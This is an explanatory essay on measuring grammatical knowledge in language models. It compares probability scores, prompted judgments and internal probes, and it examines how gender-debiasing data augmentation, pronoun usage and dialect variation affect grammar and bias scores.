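Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, explain why comparing a model's probabilities and asking it a question can give different results. A researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or put the same words inside a question about which word is likely to come next. The results would match if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but nothing in its training guarantees that it can. The model must also understand the question and put the result into an answer. Hu and colleagues later pointed out that a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could have learned all the rules and still fail a question that uses it.

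Hu and Levy tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. For grammar they used 735 sentence pairs and three wordings of the question. In one experiment they asked about each sentence separately, and in another they showed both sentences and asked which was better. The second experiment partly addresses the objection that pair scores have an unfair advantage over single judgments, because both methods used the pair. Showing both sentences improved the answers of every model that did better than chance, but comparing probabilities still gave the best results.

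They also measured how closely the strength of a model's preference in its answers matched its log-ratio. The match was worse for tasks and wordings further from predicting the next word. They think a model's probabilities are closer to its competence, a linguist's term for underlying knowledge of a language, and its answers are closer to performance. They still see a use for asking models questions, since some things are hard to express as a probability comparison.

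### Does the divergence persist?

Current models often answer well when asked about grammar. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 English pairs, using eight wordings of the question. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by probability, and larger ones did better when asked.

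Both methods were accurate, but they often failed on different pairs. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 between them, where 0 means the methods agree only as often as their accuracies would produce by chance and 1 means they always agree. If each method gets 90% of pairs right, a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 86.5% of pairs, and that each method gets wrong only about a third of the pairs the other gets wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that share would be a tenth.

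They then checked whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as one trained with a different random seed. They found no such advantage. A model's answers carry information about grammar, but no privileged information about that model's own probabilities.

Chen and Jumelet asked post-trained models which of two sentences was correct, in all 101 languages. The table compares the accuracy of these answers with pair accuracy by probability, both in percent.

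| Model after post-training | By probability | When asked |
|---|---|---|
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1 | 82.3 |

The six models score similarly when measured by probability, but when they are asked directly, their scores range from near chance to above their probability scores. In the two newest families, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, asking gives scores nearly as high as probability or higher, so the older assumption that probability always gives the higher score no longer holds. Llama 3 shows that Hu and Levy's warning that a bad answer doesn't prove a model lacks the grammar still applies.

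Scores also depend on how the question is asked. When Tang and Qu had the three commercial models rate each *BLiMP* sentence by itself from 1 to 5, agreement with the human majority fell from 94–95% to 81–90%. On Quebec French it fell from 90–91% to 74–79%. Ties on the five-point scale may account for part of the drop. *M-GATE*, whose list of models includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, also asks about one sentence at a time, and in this setting it found otherwise competent models near chance.

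The two methods' errors still overlap more than expected by chance, even across different models. The good English and French pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged were also harder for open models scored by probability, and Tang and Qu found the same on a Dutch test, with a gap of 13.4 points. Many of the same contrasts are hard for both methods, but a researcher can't substitute one score for the other.

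### Reading grammaticality from internal states

A model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before predicting the next token. Li and Kim tested whether these vectors separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took the vector at the final punctuation mark, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

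Their classifier, a mass-mean probe, has almost nothing to tune. It consists of the difference between the average vectors of grammatical sentences, μ₁, and ungrammatical ones, μ₀:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centering the data, they classified a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x was above zero. They usually fitted the probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different samples. They considered a probe successful on a set of sentences if it was significantly more accurate, by at least five percentage points, than probes fitted on shuffled labels.

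Li and Kim first fitted probes on the varied sentences of the LI-Adger dataset and tested them on *BLiMP*. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the 67 paradigms in the smallest model and on 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. It generally scored below pair accuracy, partly because it has to classify each sentence alone. When they let it compare the two sentences in a pair, it was up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. Some paradigms were easier for the probe in nearly all models, and others were easier for probability.

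The direction θ might only separate probable sentences from improbable ones. To check, Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. A probe that tracked probability would then fail on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

They controlled for plausibility in two ways. First they fitted probes on the plausible pairs of McCoy and Griffiths' SCaMP test and applied them to the implausible versions. Accuracy fell by 1.06 points on average. Then they computed a second direction, φ, from sentences that differ in properties such as plausibility, truth or how easy they are to picture, and removed it from θ:

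θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / |φ|²) φ

For example, if θ is (3, 1) and φ is (0, 2), the result is (3, 0), which has no component along φ. The adjusted probes worked about as well as the originals. When Li and Kim instead removed the average direction from other grammar tests, the probes dropped to chance, which shows that the procedure can destroy a signal when it removes the right direction.

The direction also generalized across kinds of error. Excluding tests on the phenomenon a probe was trained on barely changed its success rate, although probes were 6.6 points more accurate on their own phenomenon. In five strong models, probes fitted on English also worked on other languages. The loss was small in the Llama models but large in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

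These controls make it hard to maintain that models represent only likelihood, but the signal is modest. Average accuracy for the same five models was 66.6% in English and 61.4% in the other languages, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim used a deliberately simple probe and only the last layer, so these figures may be low. Wang and colleagues generally reached higher accuracies with a more flexible classifier. Their labels were imperfect, since a language model classified only 93.7% of 5,000 of their corrupted sentences as ungrammatical.

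### Checking the text a model writes

Most people who use a model care whether the sentences it writes are grammatical. Researchers can check those sentences with an acceptability classifier, a program trained on sentences that linguists or other people have labeled good or bad. They can also run the text through an error-correction tool and count the changes, or pay people to mark the mistakes.

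Each method has weaknesses. A classifier trained on short examples from linguistics papers may misjudge a long sentence in a news report. A correction tool may change style as well as grammar, and may miss an error that depends on a distant word. People are the best judges, but good models make few mistakes, so people have to read many sentences to compare them. If 1% of one model's sentences and 1.5% of another's contain an error, a study needs almost 8,000 sentences from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

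A model that writes freely can also avoid constructions it handles badly. If a change to the model damages agreement in long sentences, the model may write mostly short ones and so make few errors. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the construction.

Pair accuracy has a direct connection to output in one simple case. Suppose only two verb forms can come next, and the correct one has a log-ratio of r over the other. A model that picks words at random according to its probabilities then writes the correct form with probability

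1 / (1 + e^(−r))

With the invented log-ratio of 1.39 between "are" and "is", a model sampling between the two words would write "are" 80% of the time and "is" 20% of the time, but pair accuracy counts this as a full success. At a temperature of 0.5, which doubles the log-ratio, the error rate drops to about one in 17. A system that always takes the most likely word would never make the mistake. Pair accuracy is therefore a better guide to text produced that way, and the log-ratio is a better guide to text produced by random sampling.

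Real sentences can continue in more than two ways. Newman and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of this when they weighted GPT-2's verbs by likelihood, but they used only the model's probabilities and didn't grade text it wrote. Chen and Jumelet, Song and colleagues, and Li and Kim all compared pair accuracy with another test, but didn't grade generated text either.

Gemma 4's results are an indirect reason for caution about using pair accuracy to predict how grammatically a model writes. After post-training, its pair accuracy in the seven languages with the most text was only 91.8%. If that number predicted its writing, roughly one in 12 sentences with a contrast like those in the test would contain an agreement error, which users of a chat system in English or Spanish would notice at once. The chat format probably explains much of the gap between the score and the writing,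 because the model is trained to produce a reply in that format but the test has it score an isolated sentence. Pair accuracy may be a better guide to output for models before post-training, which predict plain text both in use and in the test.

The ability to judge sentences may be no better a guide. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children speak well before they can make explicit judgments about grammar. In models, he says, explicit judgment seems to appear after fine-tuning on small sets of instructions that contain no grammar questions, at about the stage when models become good at conversation. He leaves open whether one ability causes the other. When Chen and Jumelet asked models to choose between two sentences, Llama 3 scored 54.5%, which fits Lupyan's claim that models can't make such judgments before fine-tuning, but Gemma 4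 scored 84.4%, which doesn't.

Researchers could directly test whether pair accuracy reflects how grammatically a model writes. They would measure one model's pair accuracy at several stages of a change such as debiasing, and have people count the grammatical errors in text it wrote on the same topics at each stage. If errors rose as pair accuracy fell, a drop in the score would be a useful warning that the model's writing had become less grammatical.

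## How were grammar and bias first scored side by side?

In 2019, Zmigrod and colleagues tried to reduce gender stereotyping in models of Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. The usual remedy worked in English, but in these languages it introduced grammatical errors into the training text. A bias score alone could not detect that damage, so they also computed a grammar score from the same kind of phrases and reported the two together.

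### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the remedy counterfactual data augmentation. If a text contains "he is an engineer" far more often than "she is an engineer", a model trained on it will associate engineers with men. A program therefore copies each sentence, swaps the gendered words using a dictionary of pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress", and adds the copies to the text, so that it mentions male and female engineers equally often. Zhao and colleagues independently devised a closely related method in the same year. According to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), researchers have used augmentation widely because it is simple, although the word lists can take a lot of work to compile and the training text roughly doubles in size.

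Lu and colleagues measured bias in a language model by comparing how likely an occupation is after "He is a" and after "She is a". In one of their examples, "doctor" has a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", a gap of 0.05 in favor of men. The pronoun comes before the scored word, so the gap does not depend on whether "he" is a more common word than "she". They averaged the absolute gap over all occupations, so that a lean towards men for doctors could not offset a lean towards women for nurses.

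Lu and colleagues also reported task accuracy beside bias. For a system that works out which words in a text refer to the same person, augmentation cut the bias measure from 3.00 to 1.03, while accuracy rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. That accuracy score covers one task and is little evidence of grammatical ability. But they did recognize that the copied sentences had to be grammatical. Their program changes "her" to "him" or "his" depending on its role in the sentence, and it doesn't change "Queen Elizabeth".

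### Why swapping words breaks agreement

Such rules mostly work in English, where few words change with gender. In Spanish, "The German engineer is very skilled" is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" if the engineer is a man. Replacing only the noun gives "El ingeniera alemán es muy experto", which has three errors, because "el", "alemán" and "experto" must become "la", "alemana" and "experta". The kinds of words that need changing also differ between languages. For example, verbs mark gender in Hebrew but not in Spanish.

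Changing the gender of every word doesn't work either. In their conference slides, Zmigrod and colleagues use the German sentence "Der Arzt sitzt auf einem Stuhl" (the male doctor sits on a chair). Making every word feminine produces "Die Ärztin sitzt auf einer Stuhl", which is ungrammatical because "Stuhl" is always masculine.

An example with invented counts shows how each kind of swap changes the training text. Suppose the original contains "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) 90 times and "La ingeniera buena" (the good female engineer) 10 times. One program copies each phrase and changes only the noun, while another also changes every word that has to agree with the noun.

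| Phrase | Original text | Noun swapped | All agreeing words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| La ingeniera buena | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| La ingeniero buena (ungrammatical) | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Swapping only the noun makes the errors as common as the correct phrases. It also doesn't reduce the bias, because the correct masculine phrase is still nine times as common as the correct feminine one. Changing the noun and all the words that agree with it balances the text without adding errors.

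### Converting the whole sentence

Zmigrod and colleagues built a program that makes the full change in four steps. It first analyzes the sentence, recording each word's gender and number and which word it depends on. It then switches the gender of one noun that refers to a person and infers which other words must change to match. Finally, a separate model produces the new forms of those words.

The inference step uses a Markov random field, a model that scores a whole set of choices by multiplying together factors for small groups of them. Here the choices are the grammatical tags of the words, such as "feminine singular", and there is a factor for each pair of words linked in the analysis:

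Pr(tags) ∝ product over linked words i and j of φ(tag of i) × ψ(tag of i, tag of j)

The factor ψ, which the program learns from annotated text, is high when the two tags agree as the language requires for that kind of link. The factor φ equals a constant α if the word keeps its old tag and 1 if it doesn't, which discourages unnecessary changes. So with "ingeniera" fixed as feminine, "el" becomes "la" only if ψ is more than α times as high with "la" as with "el". In the experiments, α was about 2.7. In the German sentence, "Stuhl" has no direct link to the doctor, so it stays the same.

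To test the conversion, native speakers converted 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. Leaving out the switched nouns, the program produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures overstate how well it changes gender, because many words need no change. Its simpler version made 74% of the necessary gender changes in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew, compared with 51% and 40% for a few fixed rules for each language. The converted text therefore still contained agreement errors. In a typical one, the program may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor" in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer). Two nouns joined by "and" can have different genders, and the program has no way to detect that both describe the same person.

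### Two log-ratios from four phrases

Zmigrod and colleagues compared the two kinds of copying using a million Wikipedia sentences in each language. They prepared three versions of the text: the original, one with naively swapped copies and one with fully converted copies. They trained a recurrent neural network on each version in each language, for a total of twelve models.

They then tested the models on short phrases that combine a noun for a person with "good", "bad", "smart" or "beautiful". They chose the first two adjectives because people should use them equally of men and women, and the other two because they expected them to reveal stereotypes. Each noun and adjective give four phrases, two grammatical and two not. These are the log-probabilities for "the good engineer" in Spanish:

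| Training text | El ingeniero bueno | La ingeniera buena | El ingeniera bueno (ungrammatical) | La ingeniero buena (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | −27.63 | −31.34 | −32.22 | −33.22 |
| Naive swap | −27.80 | −31.65 | −27.06 | −32.80 |
| Full conversion | −28.50 | −30.46 | −33.49 | −33.56 |

Each number is the logarithm of a prefix probability. The stereotyping score is the log-ratio of the two grammatical phrases:

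stereotyping = log P(El ingeniero bueno) − log P(La ingeniera buena)

It is positive if the model favors the man and negative if it favors the woman. The grammaticality score compares each grammatical phrase with a version that has the wrong noun, and averages the two log-ratios:

grammaticality = ½ × [log P(El ingeniero bueno) − log P(El ingeniera bueno) + log P(La ingeniera buena) − log P(La ingeniero buena)]

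For the model trained on the original text, stereotyping is −27.63 + 31.34 = 3.71. The two grammar comparisons are 4.59 and 1.88, so grammaticality is 3.24.

### Results in four languages

Full conversion divided the stereotyping score by 2.5 on average, with factors ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. The score is a log-ratio, so if a score of 2.5 is divided by 2.5, for example, the masculine phrase goes from about 12 times as likely as the feminine one to 2.7 times. Naive swapping reduced stereotyping in only some of the languages.

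The languages differ in ways that could affect the result. About 20% of the Spanish and Hebrew sentences contained a noun for a person from the team's lists, compared with 10% in Italian and 7% in French, so there was less text to augment in Italian and French. The lists ranged from 95 noun pairs in Hebrew to 259 in Spanish.

The stereotyping score can be positive or negative, so if a model favors men for some nouns and women for others, the average can look balanced. For Spanish, Zmigrod and colleagues therefore also separated out the nouns that appeared in one gender at least 75% of the time. Stereotyping fell clearly for both male-leaning and female-leaning nouns.

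The grammar results were less uniform. In every language except Hebrew, full conversion lowered the grammaticality score less than the naive swap did, and in some cases the score was higher than with the original text. The team attributes the Hebrew result to the lower accuracy of its conversion program in that language. The team's summary claim that stereotyping fell "without any sacrifice to grammaticality" is too strong for Hebrew. The team trained only one model for each version of the text, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

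### The engineer phrases in full

The paper's appendix lists the log-probabilities of all 16 Spanish phrases about engineers. The scores below are differences between those log-probabilities, and the paper doesn't include the scores or their averages.

| Adjective | Stereotyping: original | Naive swap | Full conversion | Grammaticality: original | Naive swap | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
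| good | 3.71 | 3.85 | 1.96 | 3.24 | 0.21 | 4.05 |
| bad | 0.58 | −1.27 | −0.27 | 2.90 | 0.22 | 3.76 |
| smart | 2.95 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 2.74 | 0.16 | 3.36 |
| beautiful | 2.47 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 3.07 | 0.21 | 3.81 |
| **Mean** | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 2.99 | 0.20 | 3.74 |

On the stereotyping score alone, the naive swap looks nearly as good as full conversion. With the original text, the masculine phrase is about 11 times as likely as the feminine one. The naive swap reduces this ratio to 2.7, and full conversion reduces it to 2.4. A researcher who reported only bias would have little reason to build a program that analyzes whole sentences.

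The grammaticality score falls from 2.99 to 0.20 with the naive swap and rises to 3.74 with full conversion. After the naive swap, the model gives the ungrammatical phrase the higher probability in four of the eight pairs, and "El ingeniera bueno" is about twice as likely as "El ingeniero bueno". The model gets all eight pairs right with the original text and with full conversion. Pair accuracy would therefore reveal the damage from the naive swap but not the improvement from full conversion, which appears only in the log-ratios.

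The naive swap's bias score is good partly because scores with opposite signs cancel out in the average. Its score for "bad" is −1.27, a lean towards women that offsets the lean towards men for the other adjectives. Averaging the absolute values, as Lu and colleagues did across occupations, gives 2.43 for the original, 1.64 for the naive swap and 1.02 for full conversion. This makes the gap between the naive swap and full conversion much wider.

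### Why the grammar score needs both comparisons

The two grammatical phrases together contain "El", "La", "ingeniero", "ingeniera", "bueno" and "buena", each once, and so do the two ungrammatical phrases. A model that used only word frequency would give each phrase the sum of its words' log-frequencies, so the two sides would have equal totals and the score would be zero. Length cancels in the same way. If the tokenizer splits "ingeniera" into more pieces than "ingeniero", the extra pieces lower the likelihood once on each side.

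A single comparison can reward a model for favoring a common word, as can a set of pairs in which one form is usually correct. For example, a model that always favored "ingeniero" would pass the comparison after "El" without having learned agreement.

The real data show the effect. With the original text, the comparison after "El" gives 4.59 for "good" and the comparison after "La" gives only 1.88, probably because "ingeniero" is the more common noun. Averaged over the four adjectives, the two comparisons look like this:

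| Comparison | Original text | Naive swap | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero over El ingeniera | 3.94 | −0.66 | 4.53 |
| La ingeniera over La ingeniero | 2.04 | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| Average of both | 2.99 | 0.20 | 3.74 |

The phrases with "El" alone suggest that the naive swap taught the model the opposite of the rule. Those with "La" alone suggest that it removed about half of the model's preference for correct grammar. The average suggests that the model has almost no preference for agreement left and now simply favors "ingeniera" over "ingeniero".

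It is unclear which version of the score Zmigrod and colleagues used to compare the four languages. The note to their example table describes the average, but the formula in the text contains only the comparison after "El", and their slides also show a single comparison.

Even the average covers only a small part of grammar. The words in each phrase are adjacent, so a model could score well by learning that "ingeniera" rarely follows "el". A harder test would put another noun between the words that must agree, as in "La ingeniera que trabaja con los pilotos está cansada" (the engineer who works with the pilots is tired). But the score does test the rule that this kind of augmentation is most likely to damage, and a broad grammar test might barely detect that damage.

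### What the stereotyping score adds together

The stereotyping score is not balanced this way. "El ingeniero bueno" and "La ingeniera buena" share no words, so the score includes any general preference for "El" over "La" at the start of a sentence. Lu and colleagues avoided this by scoring only the occupation after a given pronoun.

Apart from rounding, the stereotyping score is the sum of two parts that can be calculated from the same four phrases. The first is the lean towards the masculine article and adjective when the noun stays the same, averaged over both nouns. The second is the lean towards "ingeniero" when the article and adjective stay the same, averaged over their masculine and feminine forms.

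| Mean over four adjectives | Original text | Naive swap | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards masculine article and adjective | 1.48 | 1.86 | 0.10 |
| Lean towards "ingeniero" | 0.95 | −0.86 | 0.79 |
| Stereotyping score | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The naive swap and full conversion have similar stereotyping scores for different reasons. After the naive swap, the model favors the masculine article and adjective more than before, but it also favors the feminine noun, and the two preferences partly cancel. After full conversion, the preference for the masculine article and adjective almost disappears, but most of the preference for the masculine noun remains. The naive swap's score of 1.00 is therefore poor evidence that it made the model less biased.

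Subtracting the stereotyping score for one adjective from the score for another removes much of the general tilt towards one gender, as in Stepanova and colleagues' correction. If the model associated male engineers with being smart and female engineers with being beautiful, the score would be higher for "smart" than for "beautiful". The difference is 0.48 with the original text, 0.22 after the naive swap and 0.02 after full conversion. These differences are small next to the overall score of 2.43, so most of that score reflects how often the text mentions male engineers and uses masculine forms. The comparison is imperfect because "inteligente" has one form for both genders, while "hermoso" and "hermosa" may differ in frequency.

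### Two errors in the printed tables

The main table of the paper gives the naive swap a stereotyping score of 6.2 for "the good engineer", but the log-probabilities in the same column, −27.8 and −31.6, give 3.8. Both the preprint and the version in the conference proceedings contain the error. A score of 6.2 would mean that the naive swap had made stereotyping much worse than the original 3.7, but 3.8 is almost unchanged. The other scores in the table match their rows.

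The appendix also gives "El ingeniero mal" for "the bad engineer", although the paper's list of adjectives has "malo". The correct form after a noun is "malo", while "mal" is the short form used before a noun and also means "badly". If the team tested "mal", the prefix probability would include sentences that begin "El ingeniero mal pagado" (the badly paid engineer), so it would not give a valid score for "bad". Leaving out that adjective makes the naive swap look worse on bias. The mean stereotyping scores become 3.04 for the original text, 1.76 for the naive swap and 1.27 for full conversion. The grammaticality scores barely change, at 3.01, 0.19 and 3.74.

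### Who has used the paired scores since

Later researchers have used the sentence conversion, but no one seems to have used the two log-ratios together. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, used the conversion program to make training sentences for systems that translate from English into Spanish, French and Italian. With a mixture of converted, random and handwritten sentences, the share of translations with the correct gender rose from 55.8% to 78.8% in Spanish, from 53.5% to 75.1% in French and from 41.2% to 60.2% in Italian. They reported BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, instead of a grammar score, and it fell by at most 0.4 points on any test set. BLEU is not very sensitive to agreement errors, since a wrong article is only one word in a sentence.

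Naik and colleagues also had to repair the program. In French and Italian it rarely marked articles for change, and the model that produces new word forms often left the profession's name unchanged. They added a rule for articles and looked up most of the forms in a dictionary. These faults may help explain the weak Italian result of 2019. Native speakers had checked the conversion only in Spanish and Hebrew, so the converted Italian text could have contained many feminine nouns with masculine articles.

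Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, used the same approach to study how models represent gender and number in Spanish, but replaced the Markov random field with a hand-written procedure. They found that RoBERTa was much more likely to predict "hermosa" (beautiful) for feminine nouns and "racional" (rational) for masculine ones. They needed grammatical sentences for a fair comparison, but did not use ungrammatical ones to score the model's grammar.

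*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) comes close to the four-phrase design in Dutch. Its 5,148 sentences vary the gender of the person, the form of the profession and whether the combination fits a stereotype. But it leaves out ungrammatical combinations such as "De man is een verpleegster" (the man is a female nurse), so it can't give a grammar score. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) calls log-probability ratios a common metric, so the bias half of the method is still in common use.

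Others have tried to avoid creating the errors. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, criticize dictionary swapping for producing ungrammatical text and train a model to write the copies instead. *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023) notes the same problem for Hindi. It swaps words first and then translates the resulting sentences into six Indian languages, relying on the translation system for grammatical agreement.

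Researchers who do check for side effects now tend to use broader measures. Nastas's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Reducing Gender Bias in a Dutch Language Model through Counterfactual Data Substitution*, tested whether the model could still recognize names and parts of speech. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, describe damage to language modeling as a continuing drawback of augmentation. They measure it with StereoSet, a bias test that also records how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one, and report a number that combines this with the bias score. A test of that kind could easily miss the damage that Zmigrod and colleagues were looking for, because "El ingeniera bueno" is ungrammatical but still makes sense.

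## Can a grammar test also measure bias?

A grammar score and a bias score can overlap even if they come from separate tests, because some grammar pairs have a right answer only under an assumption about gender. Warstadt and colleagues note this in an appendix to *BLiMP*. They mark "Mary hugged himself" as wrong, so a model needs at least a weak association between the name Mary and women to get the pair right. Debiasing can lower the grammar score by weakening that association, even if the model still follows the rule that "himself" must match the gender of the person it refers to.

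### Pairs that depend on a name

The appendix gives one example from each of the 67 paradigms. In four of these examples, the label is correct only if a certain name belongs to a woman. The table lists those four with the percent accuracy of the 5-gram model, GPT-2 and individual people.

| Marked as right | Marked as wrong | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine can't help herself | Katherine can't help himself | 44 | 99 | 96 |
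| Carlos said that Lori helped him | Carlos said that Lori helped himself | 95 | 99 | 95 |
| Mark imagines Erin might admire herself | Mark imagines Erin might admire himself | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Nancy could say every guy hides himself | Every guy could say Nancy hides himself | 52 | 82 | 83 |

A model that did not associate names with gender would perform at chance on the Katherine pairs. If its accuracy there fell from 99% to 50%, its overall score would fall by 49/67, or 0.73 points. If the Erin and Nancy paradigms also fell to 50%, the total loss would be (49 + 23 + 32)/67 = 1.55 points. Accuracy on the Lori paradigm would probably stay high. The 5-gram model scores 95% on it, most likely because "him" is much more common than "himself", so a model can score well without associating Lori with women. If that paradigm fell to 50% too, the total loss would be 2.28 points.

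These losses are small but similar in size to the differences that researchers look for after debiasing. They grow if the researcher averages *BLiMP*'s 12 phenomena with equal weight. The Katherine paradigm is one of only two that test the agreement of words like "herself", so the same fall from 99% to 50% lowers that average by about 2.0 points instead of 0.73.

Whether debiasing weakens a model's association between names and pronouns may depend on whether the list of swapped words includes names. Suppose a training text has "herself" after "Mary" 990 times and "himself" 10 times. A program that copies every sentence and swaps only the pronouns adds 990 sentences like "Mary hugged himself" and 10 like "Mary hugged herself". Each form now occurs 1,000 times, and the log-ratio that a perfect model would learn falls from 4.60 to 0. If the program also swaps "Mary" and "John", and the sentences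 about John mirror those about Mary, the ratio for "Mary" stays at 99 to 1. Some researchers have extended the swaps to names, so two studies that both report counterfactual data augmentation could get different grammar scores only because one of them swapped names.

It isn't obvious that a model should lose the association between names and gender. Most people called Mary are women, and a model that predicts text well will reflect that. But a model that rules out a man called Mary, or a person called Mary who uses "they", treats a tendency as a rule. A lower score on the Katherine paradigm may therefore be an unwanted side effect of debiasing or part of its purpose, and the overall average doesn't show which.

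### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

Warstadt and colleagues also mark "Mary hugged themselves" as wrong and never include "Mary hugged themself". Many people use "they" for one person, because that person prefers it or because the speaker doesn't know the person's gender. A model that has learned this usage can lose points for preferring "themselves" after a name but can't gain any for preferring "themself".

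Grammar-correction software has a similar problem, which matters if a researcher uses it to count the mistakes in a model's writing. Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023) tested several such systems in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*. Their summary for Grammarly, *Improving the Performance of NLP Systems on the Gender-Neutral "They"* (2023), gives an example of a system replacing a singular "they" with a masculine pronoun. The systems' F-scores, which combine how many errors they find with how many of their corrections are right, were 6% to 9% lower on text with many singular uses of "they". The team found no such gap between "he" and "she".

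Lund and colleagues suspected that the systems had seen too few examples. They wrote a program that replaces a pronoun referring to one person with "they" and adjusts the verb, so "she walks" becomes "they walk". Training one system on the new sentences cut the gap from about 5.9% to 1.4%. They made the test sentences with the same technique, so the improvement may be smaller on text people write.

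Some tests avoid the problem with names by stating the pronouns first. *MISGENDERED* (2023) gives the model a sentence such as "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself" and then asks it to fill a gap in a sentence about Aamari. Models chose the correct pronoun 34.2% of the time for gender-neutral pronouns and 7.7% for newer ones such as "xe". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports the accuracy for "he" and "she" as about 76%. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that nearly all models tended to use "he" or "she" when they failed on newer pronouns.

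Those low figures are out of date for at least some models. Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, filled the gap with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" in turn and took the version with the highest likelihood as the model's choice. The open model Mixtral-8x22B got every "xe" item right on the sentences from *MISGENDERED*. Their test offered only four pronouns, while the original also included rarer ones such as "thon", so the two results are not fully comparable.

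They also had six models continue the same texts freely and checked the first pronoun in each continuation. This check disagreed with the likelihood test on 20.2% of items, and on 24.2% of those with "xe". On the *MISGENDERED* items, the correlation between the two results was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every model and pronoun, so passing an item by likelihood barely predicted whether the model would use the right pronoun when writing. Some of the disagreement comes from the automatic check, because the first pronoun may refer to someone else. The team also read 2,400 continuations and found some that avoided pronouns altogether or added other gendered words, which a pronoun check cannot assess.

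### One variety of English

*BLiMP* tests mainstream American English. Warstadt and colleagues mark "Suzy don't lie" as wrong, but note that some speakers would accept it and that the test could therefore penalize a model that follows another dialect.

The use of "don't" with every subject, as in "He don't like me", is widespread. eWAVE, an atlas of 77 varieties of English, pidgins and creoles, rates this feature (*Invariant don't for all persons in the present tense*) as pervasive in 15 varieties, fairly common in 26, extremely rare in 13 and absent in 14, with no rating for the other nine. It is pervasive in East Anglian English, spoken in eastern England, for example. According to *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), speakers of African American English can also leave the ending off other verbs, as in "He eat", or omit "is", as in "She tall".

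The form that the test marks as wrong is the usual one for some speakers, as may be the case with the Ukrainian vocative. If a model's training text uses "don't" in a share d of such sentences and "doesn't" in the rest, a model that learns the text perfectly has a log-ratio of log((1 − d)/d). This is 4.60 when d is 1% and −0.41 when d is 60%. In the second case, the model fails the pair because it has learned its training text well.

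Six of the 67 paradigms test subject–verb agreement, and GPT-2 scores 89.0% on them. If half of the pairs in these paradigms have singular subjects, a model that always prefers the verb without "-s" would fail that half and lose about four points on *BLiMP* as a whole. A pair like "Suzy doesn't lie" and "Suzy don't lie" works much like a bias pair because both sentences are correct for some speakers, so the log-ratio partly measures a preference for the standard variety.

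Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found such a preference in a likelihood-based study of dialect, though not with grammar pairs. She compared reasoning problems in standard American English with the same problems in African American English. She measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Across nine open models, average entropy was higher on the African American English version in 93.0% of pairs. The figure was the same when she split the text into single characters, so the tokenizer alone cannot explain it. The two versions differ in spelling and vocabulary as well as grammar, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference in entropy is due to grammar.

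Other dialect tests mostly measure performance on tasks. *DiaLLM* (2026) evaluates models on language-understanding tasks rewritten in African American English and on tests of sarcasm and sentiment in British, Indian and Australian English. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) contains minimal pairs for 22 features, such as the missing article in "chair is black". But each pair contrasts a dialect form with a standard one, because the purpose was to train programs to recognize the features.

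A grammar test for a dialect would need pairs in which speakers of that dialect reject one of the sentences. In African American English, "be" before a verb marks something that happens repeatedly, as in "They be waking up too early". An invented pair could be "They be waking up early every day" and "They be waking up early right now", where the second sentence breaks that rule. Speakers of the dialect would have to confirm the labels, and a researcher would have to check that "every day" isn't simply the more common phrase.

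### Mistakes in bias tests

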